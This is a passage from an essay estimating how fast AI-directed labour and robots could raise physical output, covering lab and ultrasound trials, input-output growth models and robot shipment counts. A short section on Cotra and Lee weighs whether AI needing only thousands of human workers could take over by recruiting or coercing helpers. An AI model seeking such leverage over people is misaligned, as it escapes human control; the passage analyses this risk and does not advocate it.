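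Factories could avoid part of this limit by running their machines at night, as many did during the war. Even in the lowest of these results, physical output would reach 2.3 times its starting level in four years. That is growth of about 23% a year, faster than the 19% that Christiano's four-year doubling requires of the whole economy.

### A trial with laboratory novices

The most careful test of whether AI helps beginners with complicated physical work took place in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their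 own materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. This was a surprise because AI had done well on written tests. METR (2026) points out that by early 2025 one of OpenAI's models had outperformed 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish.

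The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives no good evidence of a twofold gain, but does not rule one out.

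The way people used the models helps explain the result. They ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong advice. Four in ten of them never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show movements that are hard to describe in text.

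This test used AI as an adviser rather than a director. The novices had to notice problems, describe them and judge the answers, and the software did not watch them work. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026.

Trained researchers can make better use of AI, since they are more likely to recognise a bad suggestion. In *The Virtual Lab* (2025), Swanson and colleagues had AI agents design 92 small antibody fragments, which people then made and tested, and a few worked as hoped. AI can supply experiments worth doing, but the researchers did not measure whether it made the people doing the lab work faster.

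### What happens when software watches the work

People working under AI direction do much better when the software can monitor what they are doing and recognise a good result. Heart ultrasound is the best example. The operator has to hold a probe at exactly the right angle, which normally takes long training. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a trial in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then scanned 240 patients. Software gave them instructions for moving the probe and automatically recorded the image when it was good enough. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

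In a later trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, an expert and an AI-guided novice each scanned the same 240 patients. Five cardiologists who did not know who had done each scan found no significant difference on the main measures. Nearly all the clips that the software recorded automatically were good enough for diagnosis, but only 40.5% of those that novices recorded manually were, so the software's ability to recognise a correct view seems to have mattered a great deal. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* notes that heart scans suit this method because the standard views are so well defined. Most factory and repair jobs have no equivalent library of correct pictures.

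AI guidance has also helped with assembly and other manual skills:

- In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), people attempting physical tasks for the first time succeeded 70% of the time with AI guidance, 29% with paper instructions and 20% unaided. The guided attempts took only about three minutes on average.
- In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), people prepared instruments for a simulated knee operation. They worked faster with instructions projected into their view than with a paper manual.
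- *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* combines three randomised trials with 281 participants. Medical students performed simulated operations about as well after coaching by software as after coaching by a human expert, though three trials are too few to establish that the two are equal.

AI guidance can still fail badly when it doesn't suit the user. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people used AI-generated instructions to assemble and operate household products. They carried out fewer than half of the tasks accurately, and AI errors took up much of their time.

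Most of these trials compare beginners with and without help, or beginners with experts. They support the idea that AI could quickly retrain office workers for manual jobs, but are much weaker evidence that it could double an experienced bricklayer's output.

### Factories, kitchens and repair shops

Good trials are scarcer in ordinary manual work. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) notes that most research on AI assistants concerns desk work. Usage data at least show that some manual workers find AI useful. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* describes car technicians and industrial mechanics who use it to diagnose faults as they work. But Google found no AI use in nearly a third of heavily physical occupations, and a mechanic who asks a chatbot about an engine is still directing the job.

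Fast food offers a closer example of AI direction. In 500 US restaurants, Burger King is testing headsets with an AI voice that can recite recipes and warn managers when stocks run low (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). The system also tracks how friendly employees are to customers. The company plans to offer its wider assistant platform at all its US restaurants by the end of 2026, CDO Magazine reports. In France, Schneider Electric has introduced AI at a factory to make workers more productive rather than replace them (Miami Herald, *AI doesn't have to mean layoffs*). Neither example includes a published measurement of output per worker.

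Smart glasses would allow closer direction than a headset. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) explains that they would have to identify the current step, the right tool, what the worker has finished and what they can safely do next. They would also have to work despite noise, gloves, oil, poor connections and out-of-date instructions. A system that tracks all this can also monitor workers constantly, which may lead them to reject it.

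*Humans in the Loop* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found firms using generative AI to help novices perform like more experienced staff. It also found that professional and technical workers at some firms increasingly supervise a process they used to carry out themselves. This is the opposite of AI direction, in which software would supervise and people would carry out the work.

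### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

AI-directed labour could also make AI less dependent on particular human experts long before it could do without people. Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces might sustain an AI population many years before it became fully self-sufficient. Lee agreed that such a society was possible in theory, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand workers were enough, he said, AI could use unreliable humanoid robots instead and keep repairing them.

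Cotra then explained that she was imagining millions of robots doing most of the physical work and thousands of people doing the rest. Lee still disagreed, because the remaining jobs are so widely scattered.

Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how much robots could do. Better direction alone could not reduce the number of people needed to keep AI running to thousands. Suppose 30 million people do this work now, consistent with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. If the first two gains in the tenfold estimate made each of them six times as productive, keeping AI running would still take 5 million people. The third gain comes from adding people, so it would not lower the number needed.

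Cotra cares about how many people AI would need because the number affects whether it could take over. If AI needed tens of millions of people, they could stop it by refusing to work, but if it needed only a few thousand, it might find enough willing helpers or coerce them.

### Signs of AI-directed labour

One sign would be a rise in hiring for manual work while office employment fell. Davidson and Hadshar think manual wages might rise too, unless so many people moved into manual work that pay stayed low. But a boom in building data centres could have the same effect on hiring without any AI direction. A more specific sign would be employers dropping experience requirements for skilled manual jobs, because new recruits could follow an AI's instructions from their first day.

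Sales of wearable cameras will be hard to interpret. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes how glasses can record people's movements to train robots, so a worker wearing a camera may be recording training data rather than following an AI's instructions. Burger King's headsets are an early sign of AI direction only to the extent that they tell staff what to do next.

Output per worker at sites that rely heavily on AI would be the most informative measure. The comparison would need to involve similar products and equipment, since a new machine can raise output whoever directs the work. It would also need to cover several years, because the manufacturers that McElheran and colleagues studied did worse at first and improved later. If such sites doubled their output per worker without new machines, the tenfold estimate would become much more credible. If gains levelled off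 at the 15–30% found in most workplace experiments, nearly all of the growth in this stage would have to come from moving more people into manual work.

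## How fast could robots and factories multiply?

AI-directed labour stops raising physical output once everyone who can do manual work is doing it well. If machines learned to do that work too, growth would depend on how quickly they could make more machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses official accounts of American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even without further inventions.

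### An economy with one product

The method is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy where machines do all the work and make only one product, which serves as both material and equipment. Three numbers describe this economy:

- *a* is the value of the inputs, such as materials and energy, that it uses up for each dollar of output.
- *k* is the value of the capital, meaning machines and buildings, that it needs for each dollar of yearly output.
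- *d* is the share of that capital that wears out each year.

After paying for inputs, the economy has 1 − a left from every dollar of output. If it spends all of this on replacing worn-out capital and adding more, it grows at the rate

g = (1 − a)/k − d.

Suppose that a = 0.5, k = 0.7 and d = 0.08. An economy that produces $100 a year has $70 of capital. It uses $50 of its output as inputs and $5.60 to replace worn-out capital, which leaves $44.40 for new capital. Growth is 44.4/70, or about 0.63 a year, so output doubles in 0.693/0.63 = 1.1 years.

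This *g* is the maximum self-reproduction rate. It depends most on *k*, the amount of capital needed for production. Doubling *k* to 1.4 would lengthen the doubling time from 1.1 years to 2.5, while doubling the depreciation rate *d* to 0.16 would lengthen it only to 1.25.

Real economies grow far more slowly because they reinvest much less. Binder explains in AI Frontiers that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to work in them.

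### The calculation for 398 industries

In a real economy, making machines takes steel, and making steel takes machines. Suppose that making 100 new machines a year requires 50 tonnes of steel, 50 machines in the machine works and 50 in the steelworks. If nothing wears out, the economy adds 100 machines a year to a stock of 100, so *g* is 1. If making steel took twice as many machines, the economy would need 150 machines for the same output, and *g* would fall to 0.67, even though the machine works was as efficient as before.

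Binder applies this reasoning to 398 industries, using the equation

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x.

Here *x* lists how much each industry produces. The table *A* gives what industries buy from one another as inputs, *D* gives what they need to replace worn-out capital, and *K* gives the capital they need for each dollar of yearly output. With the right *x* and growth rate *g*, every industry makes exactly what the others need. Only one mix of industries can sustain the fastest growth rate.

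The purchase figures come from the US input-output tables for 2017, and the capital figures come from the government bureau that publishes them. Binder also counts roads, water systems and publicly owned power stations, which raises the total capital that industry relies on from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

Binder finds that with free labour, and factories running as many hours as they do now, output could grow at a rate of at most 0.61 a year, doubling in 1.1 years. If factories ran day and night, stopping only for maintenance and similar interruptions, the maximum rate would be 0.85. If they never stopped, it would be 1.38, and output would double every six months. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38, because robots could change tools and repair machines faster than people do.

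Other rich countries show a similar result. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using less detailed tables. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54.

An economy growing this fast would put most of its effort into buildings, metals and ordinary machines. Construction would rise from about 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4%, and data centres for 0.5%.

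### What robots and computing would cost

Labour would not really be free, since someone has to build the robots and computers that replace people. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000, because it contains roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. If the robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after

$30,000 ÷ $30 an hour = 1,000 hours,

or about six weeks of continuous work. At $100,000, the payback time would be nearly 20 weeks. A robot that never stopped would also replace about four people, since most people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

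This calculation shows why investors would rush to buy the first capable robots, but not how fast robots could multiply. The $30 figure depends on human wages, which might fall as robots become common. The price of a robot also covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, but an economy that keeps doubling its robots soon has to build more factories.

The robots would also need computers to control them. Binder uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that matching a human brain might take about 10^15 calculations a second. At that rate, a server with eight AI chips could provide enough computing power for about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. But the top of Carlsmith's plausible range is about 10,000 times the bottom.

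At Binder's central estimates, robots and computing lower the maximum growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56 per year. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.33, and output takes 2.1 years to double. In his AI Frontiers article, Binder calls the effect of a tenfold increase insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with a two-fifths drop in the rate. He also accepts that computing could slow growth considerably if AI needed a thousand times as much as he assumes, though he expects better software to reduce the cost soon.

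### Mining, construction delays and consumption

The table gives Binder's growth rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with doubling times in brackets. Each row after the first adds one obstacle to those in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Day and night, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
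| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| Consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

**Mining.** Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. Copper is one of the more difficult metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900, compared with about 0.5% today. Each time the concentration halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would need twice as much mining equipment per tonne. Manufacturers could often replace copper with aluminium, which is plentiful and conducts electricity well, though the wires have to be thicker. Overall,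 he expects poorer metal ores to reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a more serious limit. The world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and the rest could support roughly one doubling of the economy's capital but not a fivefold increase. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. If factories ran day and night, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries at expected 2030 prices could grow at 0.45 a year, compared with 0.79 for one powered by fossil fuels.

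The solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough. It also leaves out construction delays and consumption. If delays took off another tenth and people consumed as much as in the last row of the table, output would double in about three and a half years, still slightly faster than the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

**Delays.** A half-built factory ties up steel and machines that could otherwise be producing something. In a one-product economy that would grow at rate *q* without delays, a delay of τ years reduces growth to the value of *g* that solves

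g = q·e^(−g·τ).

If *q* is 0.8, a delay of one year reduces *g* to about 0.49. The same delay reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster, so doubling *q* to 1.6 would raise *g* by only about half, to 0.75.

Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install things throughout construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, his model still gives a growth rate of 0.46 a year before he adds mining costs and consumption.

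**Consumption.** The largest reduction comes from people using part of the output themselves. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much a society would choose to save:

growth rate = (g − ρ)/η.

Here ρ measures how much people prefer benefits now to benefits later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The last row of the table matches a ρ of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5. For example, the first column is (0.45 − 0.1)/1.5, or about 0.23.

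Nobody knows whether these values would apply to such an unusual economy. Competition could push saving much higher. If two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would produce more than twice as much after two years. Demand for goods is also unlikely to run out early. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

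### Several years to the first doubling

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers, so it could not begin doubling every year as soon as capable AI appeared.

A simple calculation shows how long the first doubling might take. Suppose investors put a share *s* of today's output each year into a fully automated part of the economy that reinvests everything it makes. If that part grows at rate *g* and needs κ dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, its output matches today's whole economy after

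t = (1/g)·ln(1 + κ·g/s) years.

With g = 0.6 and κ = 3, investing 13% of output, roughly the share Americans now spend on buildings and equipment, gives a time of about 4.5 years. Investing 0.1% gives 12.5 years. Cutting investment 130-fold less than triples the time because the automated part soon provides most of its own growth.

Binder also modelled the transition in more detail, with 71 industries competing for each other's products while people go on consuming at least as much as they do now. In his article for AI Frontiers, he reports that total production would take several years to double. Machinery and metal production could double within months because those industries start so small. Electricity production would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital.

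The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. In the model, the number reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year if factories run day and night. Lee estimates that making that many humanoids would take at least 10 years after someone builds one with human abilities.

If total output followed electricity, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition. An industrial explosion of the kind Binder describes can therefore also be a slow takeoff.

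The model assumes that a single planner knows what every industry will need and starts moving resources at once, whereas real investors would hesitate, disagree and sometimes build the wrong things. It also assumes that AI and robot designs already work well at the start. On the other hand, companies would probably have built many robots and power stations before AI could do every job, which would shorten the transition. Binder considers both effects hard to estimate.

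Converting existing buildings would speed up growth only a little. Much of the capital that a fast-growing economy would not need is housing, which people are living in and which can't be used to make steel. In Binder's model, taking apart unneeded buildings and equipment for reuse brings the first doubling of electricity forward by a few months at most.

### Rising prices and factory jobs at first

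Binder expects robots to raise both the prices of physical goods and the demand for factory workers at first, because investors would try to buy machinery, materials and construction work faster than anyone could supply them. A dairy that needed a new bottling machine would have to outbid companies building robot factories.

Higher prices would make it worthwhile to reopen idle factories and add shifts. Until there were enough robots, people would do much of the extra work, and Binder thinks factory employment could plausibly rise for as long as the boom lasted. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might take some of the new factory jobs, perhaps with AI telling them what to do. Interest rates would probably rise, since few people would lend at 5% if a factory could earn back its cost in a year or two.

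Both effects should reverse later. As robots multiplied, employers would need fewer people, and goods would become cheap once production had caught up with investment. Binder doesn't say when. His transition model suggests that machinery shortages would ease before electricity shortages, so machine tools might already be getting cheaper while power remained expensive.

The early effects depend on what investors believe. If they were convinced that capable robots were coming, they would bid up machinery prices, even if they turned out to be wrong. But if robots improved gradually, suppliers would have time to expand, and prices might hardly rise. Higher prices and more factory jobs would be consistent with Binder's path, but a large military spending programme could also produce them.

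### Different production methods

So far Binder has assumed that machines use the same methods as people do now. In a later part of the series, he asks how much faster the economy could grow if managers chose methods to suit cheap robot labour, while still using only techniques that industry uses now or has used in the past. He considers four changes:

- Factories without people don't need offices, canteens, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this change.
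- AI could bring average factories closer to the best ones. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant, but he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.
- Equipment could be cheaper and less durable. If output doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years spends most of its life as a negligible part of the economy, so there is little reason to pay for such a long life.
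- Producers could use more labour and less machinery, since a robot and its computing might cost about 8% of a human wage.

With the shortest construction delays he considers realistic, the first change alone raises the maximum growth rate to 0.88 a year. All four changes together raise it to between 1.3 and 1.4, a doubling time of about six months.

Binder also allows the model to use production methods from as far back as 1947. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, so its free-labour maximum growth rate has fallen by more than half since then. An old steelworks that employed fifty people could suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five people and far more equipment. Combining old methods with the first three changes gives a growth rate of 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months.

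The estimates become less reliable with each step. Removing offices is straightforward, but machines that have changed completely are harder to compare than a tonne of steel from 1947 and a modern one. These rates also omit consumption and the cost of poorer mineral deposits, so they aren't directly comparable with the two-year doubling at the bottom of the earlier table.

### Energy as the tightest limit

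In the next part of the series, Binder asks which industry would limit growth most. For each industry he calculates a payback time *T*, how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. The economy cannot grow faster than 1/*T* for any industry it depends on.

Energy is the slowest industry to replace its own inputs. If solar panels supplied all the power, electricity generation would take 1.57 years to replace the energy and materials it uses, compared with less than three weeks for iron and steel. That alone would limit the economy's growth rate to 1/1.57 = 0.64 per year. Other industries need capital too, which lowers the limit to 0.48 per year.

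Binder finds a maximum rate of 1.15 a year with today's mix of fuels and no human workers to accommodate. Free energy would raise this only to about 1.5, because the economy would still have to make machine tools, steel and everything else.

Better solar technology could make energy much less of a limit on growth. Most of the material in a solar panel protects it from decades of weather. Binder describes a thin panel that would last one year. In about 10 days, a system of these panels, with storage and 1,000 km of power lines, could generate as much energy as it took to build. If we include the factories that make this equipment and the delays in building them, the energy system could double in about 16 days.

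Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers have not yet produced on a large scale. The 16-day limit also applies only to energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might take longer, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse. His calculation makes a permanent energy limit of one or two years look unlikely, but it is little help in predicting the first years after automation, when builders would have to use the panels they could already buy.

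### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots in the world could double in about one year with today's physical technology, once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. The last doubling took six years.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they own. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would take about two years to produce as much as they owned. In the one-product formula, this makes (1 − a)/k equal to 2.6/5.4, or 0.48. With 8% depreciation, output would grow at a rate of 0.40 a year and double in 1.7 years. They expect good AI management to shorten this to about a year or less.

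The other method starts with a robot that costs $100,000. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year, and the robot does six times as much by working day and night at the level of an excellent worker. Its work is worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, because new robots would need new factories, and building factories in weeks would be extremely expensive. They then shorten it to about a year, since AI would replace the people who now design robots and manage their production.

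The two methods give similar answers, but mainly after large adjustments that the data don't determine. The agreement with Binder also provides little independent support, because he helped to suggest the first method. For real conditions, Davidson and Hadshar conclude with a looser range of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

### Would growth accelerate?

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Economists call the relationship a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if robots and other machines became twice as cheap to make, the same resources would build twice as many, so the growth rate would double. They collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve:

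| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware industries | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy industries | 2 to 10 |
| Chemical industries | 1 to 10 |

One estimate is that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. If it took three doublings, and the number of robots doubled every year at first, the next three doublings would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. After four and a half years there would be 64 times as many robots as at the start, compared with 23 times as many if the number kept doubling once a year.

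If this pattern continued indefinitely, there would be infinitely many robots after six years, so something must stop it. By the time robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, the most favourable learning curve Davidson and Hadshar consider would give a doubling time of less than a second, which mainly shows that nobody should extend these curves that far. They prefer to use living things as a guide to the eventual doubling time. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

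Binder's figures show a weakness in applying a learning curve to robots alone. Even if robots and computing were free, his central growth rate would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61. For growth to double, buildings, power stations and ordinary machinery would also have to become much cheaper. A learning curve predicts that costs fall each time cumulative production doubles. Robot makers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so they could double that total many times in a few years. Doubling the total for steel would take much longer, because steelmakers would have to make as much again as they have produced over centuries.

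Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that another kind of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back growth. Their argument that growth would eventually accelerate is still plausible, because millions of AI researchers could look for cheaper building methods without waiting for experience to accumulate. But the argument gives little reason to expect the growth rate to double after the first one or two doublings of the robot population.

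### Is full automation likely?

Every estimate in this section assumes AI and robots that can do all the work in mines, factories, power stations and building sites. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. He is right, since someone who thinks capable robots are 50 years away could accept all of Binder's arithmetic.

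Binder replies that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. He also points out that the economy can multiply its factories without automating every job, since it doesn't need robot doctors, lawyers or babysitters to do so.

### Repairs, old data and tacit knowledge

Lee worries that robots' elbows might fail after a week. If each failure destroyed the robot, a $30,000 robot would not earn back its cost. At $30 an hour, it would do only about $5,000 of work in a week, and it would need to last 1,000 hours to break even. But if a new elbow cost $1,000 and another robot could fit it, the original would still be profitable.

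Ordinary machinery is less of a concern, because the tables already include what industry spends on maintaining and replacing it. If running machines day and night wore them out proportionally faster, Binder's growth rate would fall by only about 0.025. The robots themselves are more uncertain, because nobody has years of records from millions of working humanoids. Binder therefore assumes that making them takes a mixture of the inputs used to make machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment.

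The tables describe 2017, but their age probably matters little because industrial methods change slowly. The maximum rate has fallen by more than half since 1947, or about 1% a year, so nine more years might lower it by roughly a tenth. Binder adds AI data centres and robots separately, using newer figures.

A deeper limitation of input-output tables is that they list what factories buy but not what their workers know. An essay in American Affairs argues that knowledge of production is "hard-won and iterative", and that a country that loses it cannot work it out again from first principles. Wang's *How Technology Grows* adds that this knowledge moves between companies and their suppliers, which is one reason successful industries cluster. A new factory with the right machines might therefore produce very little at first.

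AI has an advantage in learning to run difficult machines, because once one system has the skill, its developer can copy it to every similar factory. Even if every new factory and machine produced only half as much as it should in its first year, the effect would resemble an extra six-month delay on all capital, which in Binder's model lengthens the doubling time from about 13 months to 15. Learning would have to take much longer to prevent rapid growth, as it might for a country building an entire industry it had never had.

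### Supply chains and permits

Econlib's *The Supply Web* argues that the modern economy is a single worldwide web in which each product depends on countless others, rather than a set of separate chains that a country could bring home one at a time. Binder, by contrast, treats the United States as if it could make everything itself. A table with 398 industries can also hide a shortage of one essential machine, such as the most advanced lithography machine, inside a much larger category.

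Binder's results for other countries are only a partial answer, because those countries also depend on imports. A better reply is that the world as a whole imports nothing, so no country would need to be self-sufficient if trade stayed open during the build-out. Binder also thinks robots could often use older types of chip, which are easier to make in large numbers. But if rival countries cut off each other's supplies, the first doubling could take considerably longer than in his model.

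Permits are another reason for delay. The research group Forethought, which published the podcast interview, says Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under "heavy regulation". Waiting for a permit costs less than waiting for a half-finished factory, because little capital is tied up. But if approval took three years and output doubled every year, developers would have to apply for the factories of an economy eight times as large as the current one. Officials who struggle with today's applications might not be able to process that many, even with AI's help.

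A government could also refuse permission. Binder argues in AI Frontiers that this would only move the factories elsewhere, since the profits would be enormous and many places could host them. The history of nuclear power partly supports him, because it shows that refusals can last for decades without stopping a technology everywhere. Italy closed its last nuclear station in 1990 and Germany in 2023, but China kept building them. If a country with a tenth of the world's industry allowed robot factories and its output doubled every year, it would match the rest of the world's present output in just over three years.

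## How many robots are at work, and what can they do unaided?

Binder's growth rates are based on robots that can already do every job in a mine or factory. Many robots are at work in late 2026, but they are specialised. Most are arms that weld, lift or pack the same few objects, or wheeled machines that carry goods around a warehouse. The number of humanoid robots, which might replace people directly, is growing much faster, but most perform for audiences, show visitors around or record data for training other robots.

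### Factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the standard count. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 that year, including 354,000 (59%) in China. The United States came second with about 38,500. Installations fell in Japan and Germany.

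The number of robots in operation has slightly more than doubled in seven years. Davidson and Hadshar, using earlier figures, put the last doubling at six years. At 9% growth a year, the next doubling would take eight years. The 600,000 new robots raised the total by only about 420,000 because older ones were retired. IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year.

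Chinese production is growing faster. 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* reports that China made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, up 29% on a year earlier. That is more than IFR expects the whole world to install in 2026, so the Chinese figure must include machines that IFR leaves out. If production kept growing at 29% a year, it would double in less than three years.

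IFR also compares the number of robots with the number of manufacturing workers. The 2025 figures come from its *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), and the last column is calculated by division.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | Workers per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
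| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World average | 152 | 66 |

Even South Korean factories have nine workers for every robot. Comparing these figures with those from earlier years is risky. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) gave South Korea 1,220 robots per 10,000 workers for 2024, and its factories are unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of their robots in a year. A revision of the data is more likely.

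Outside factories, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, according to an IFR press release reproduced by LiveNews.co.nz (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Nearly half of them move goods. Most of the rest guide visitors, clean floors or do other narrow jobs.

### Counting humanoids

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies sold or made in 2025 differ by a factor of three. IFR counted about 7,000. The research firm Omdia estimated 13,000, according to Ngo (2026) in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000, as Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* reports, and IDC's figure was about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). The highest estimate, from Interact Analysis, covers robots made rather than sold. It was more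 than 20,000, ten times as many as in 2024, according to Wang (2026) in *Humanoid robot production surges*.

Differing definitions explain part of the gap. IFR's figure of 7,000 covers robots taller than 140 cm sold for industrial or professional use. That excludes the most popular humanoid, the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, which is about 130 cm tall. Companies also disagree about whether a robot needs legs to count as a humanoid. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree objects to counts that include the wheeled models of its rival AgiBot.

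The counts for 2026 are no closer together. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint gives about 22,000 worldwide, and Smart Analytics Global gives 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). But the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The industry body has an interest in a high number, and the two research firms roughly agree, so the lower figures are more credible.

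Counterpoint also tracks individual makers. The table combines its estimates for 2025 with those for the first half of 2026, from World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026), and for the third quarter, from ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Where Counterpoint published only a market share, the figure shown is that share multiplied by the total. A dash means the maker was not in the top five.

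| Maker | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,000 | 9,700 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,300 | 7,000 | 4,200 |
| UBTech | 800 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Galbot | – | 1,100 | 800 |
| Booster Robotics | – | – | 850 |
| Leju | 800 | 650 | – |
| Tesla | 800 | – | – |
| All makers | 16,000 | 22,000 | 16,000 |

These are estimates, and Unitree's own figure for 2025 is higher, at more than 5,500. All the companies in the table except Tesla are Chinese.

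Shipments rose from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half of the year to 16,000 in the third quarter. UBTech accounts for about half of the increase. Its growth came partly from a new range of lifelike robots for reception desks, exhibitions and guided tours rather than factory work. AgiBot shipped slightly fewer robots than its average for the previous two quarters.

### What the humanoids do all day

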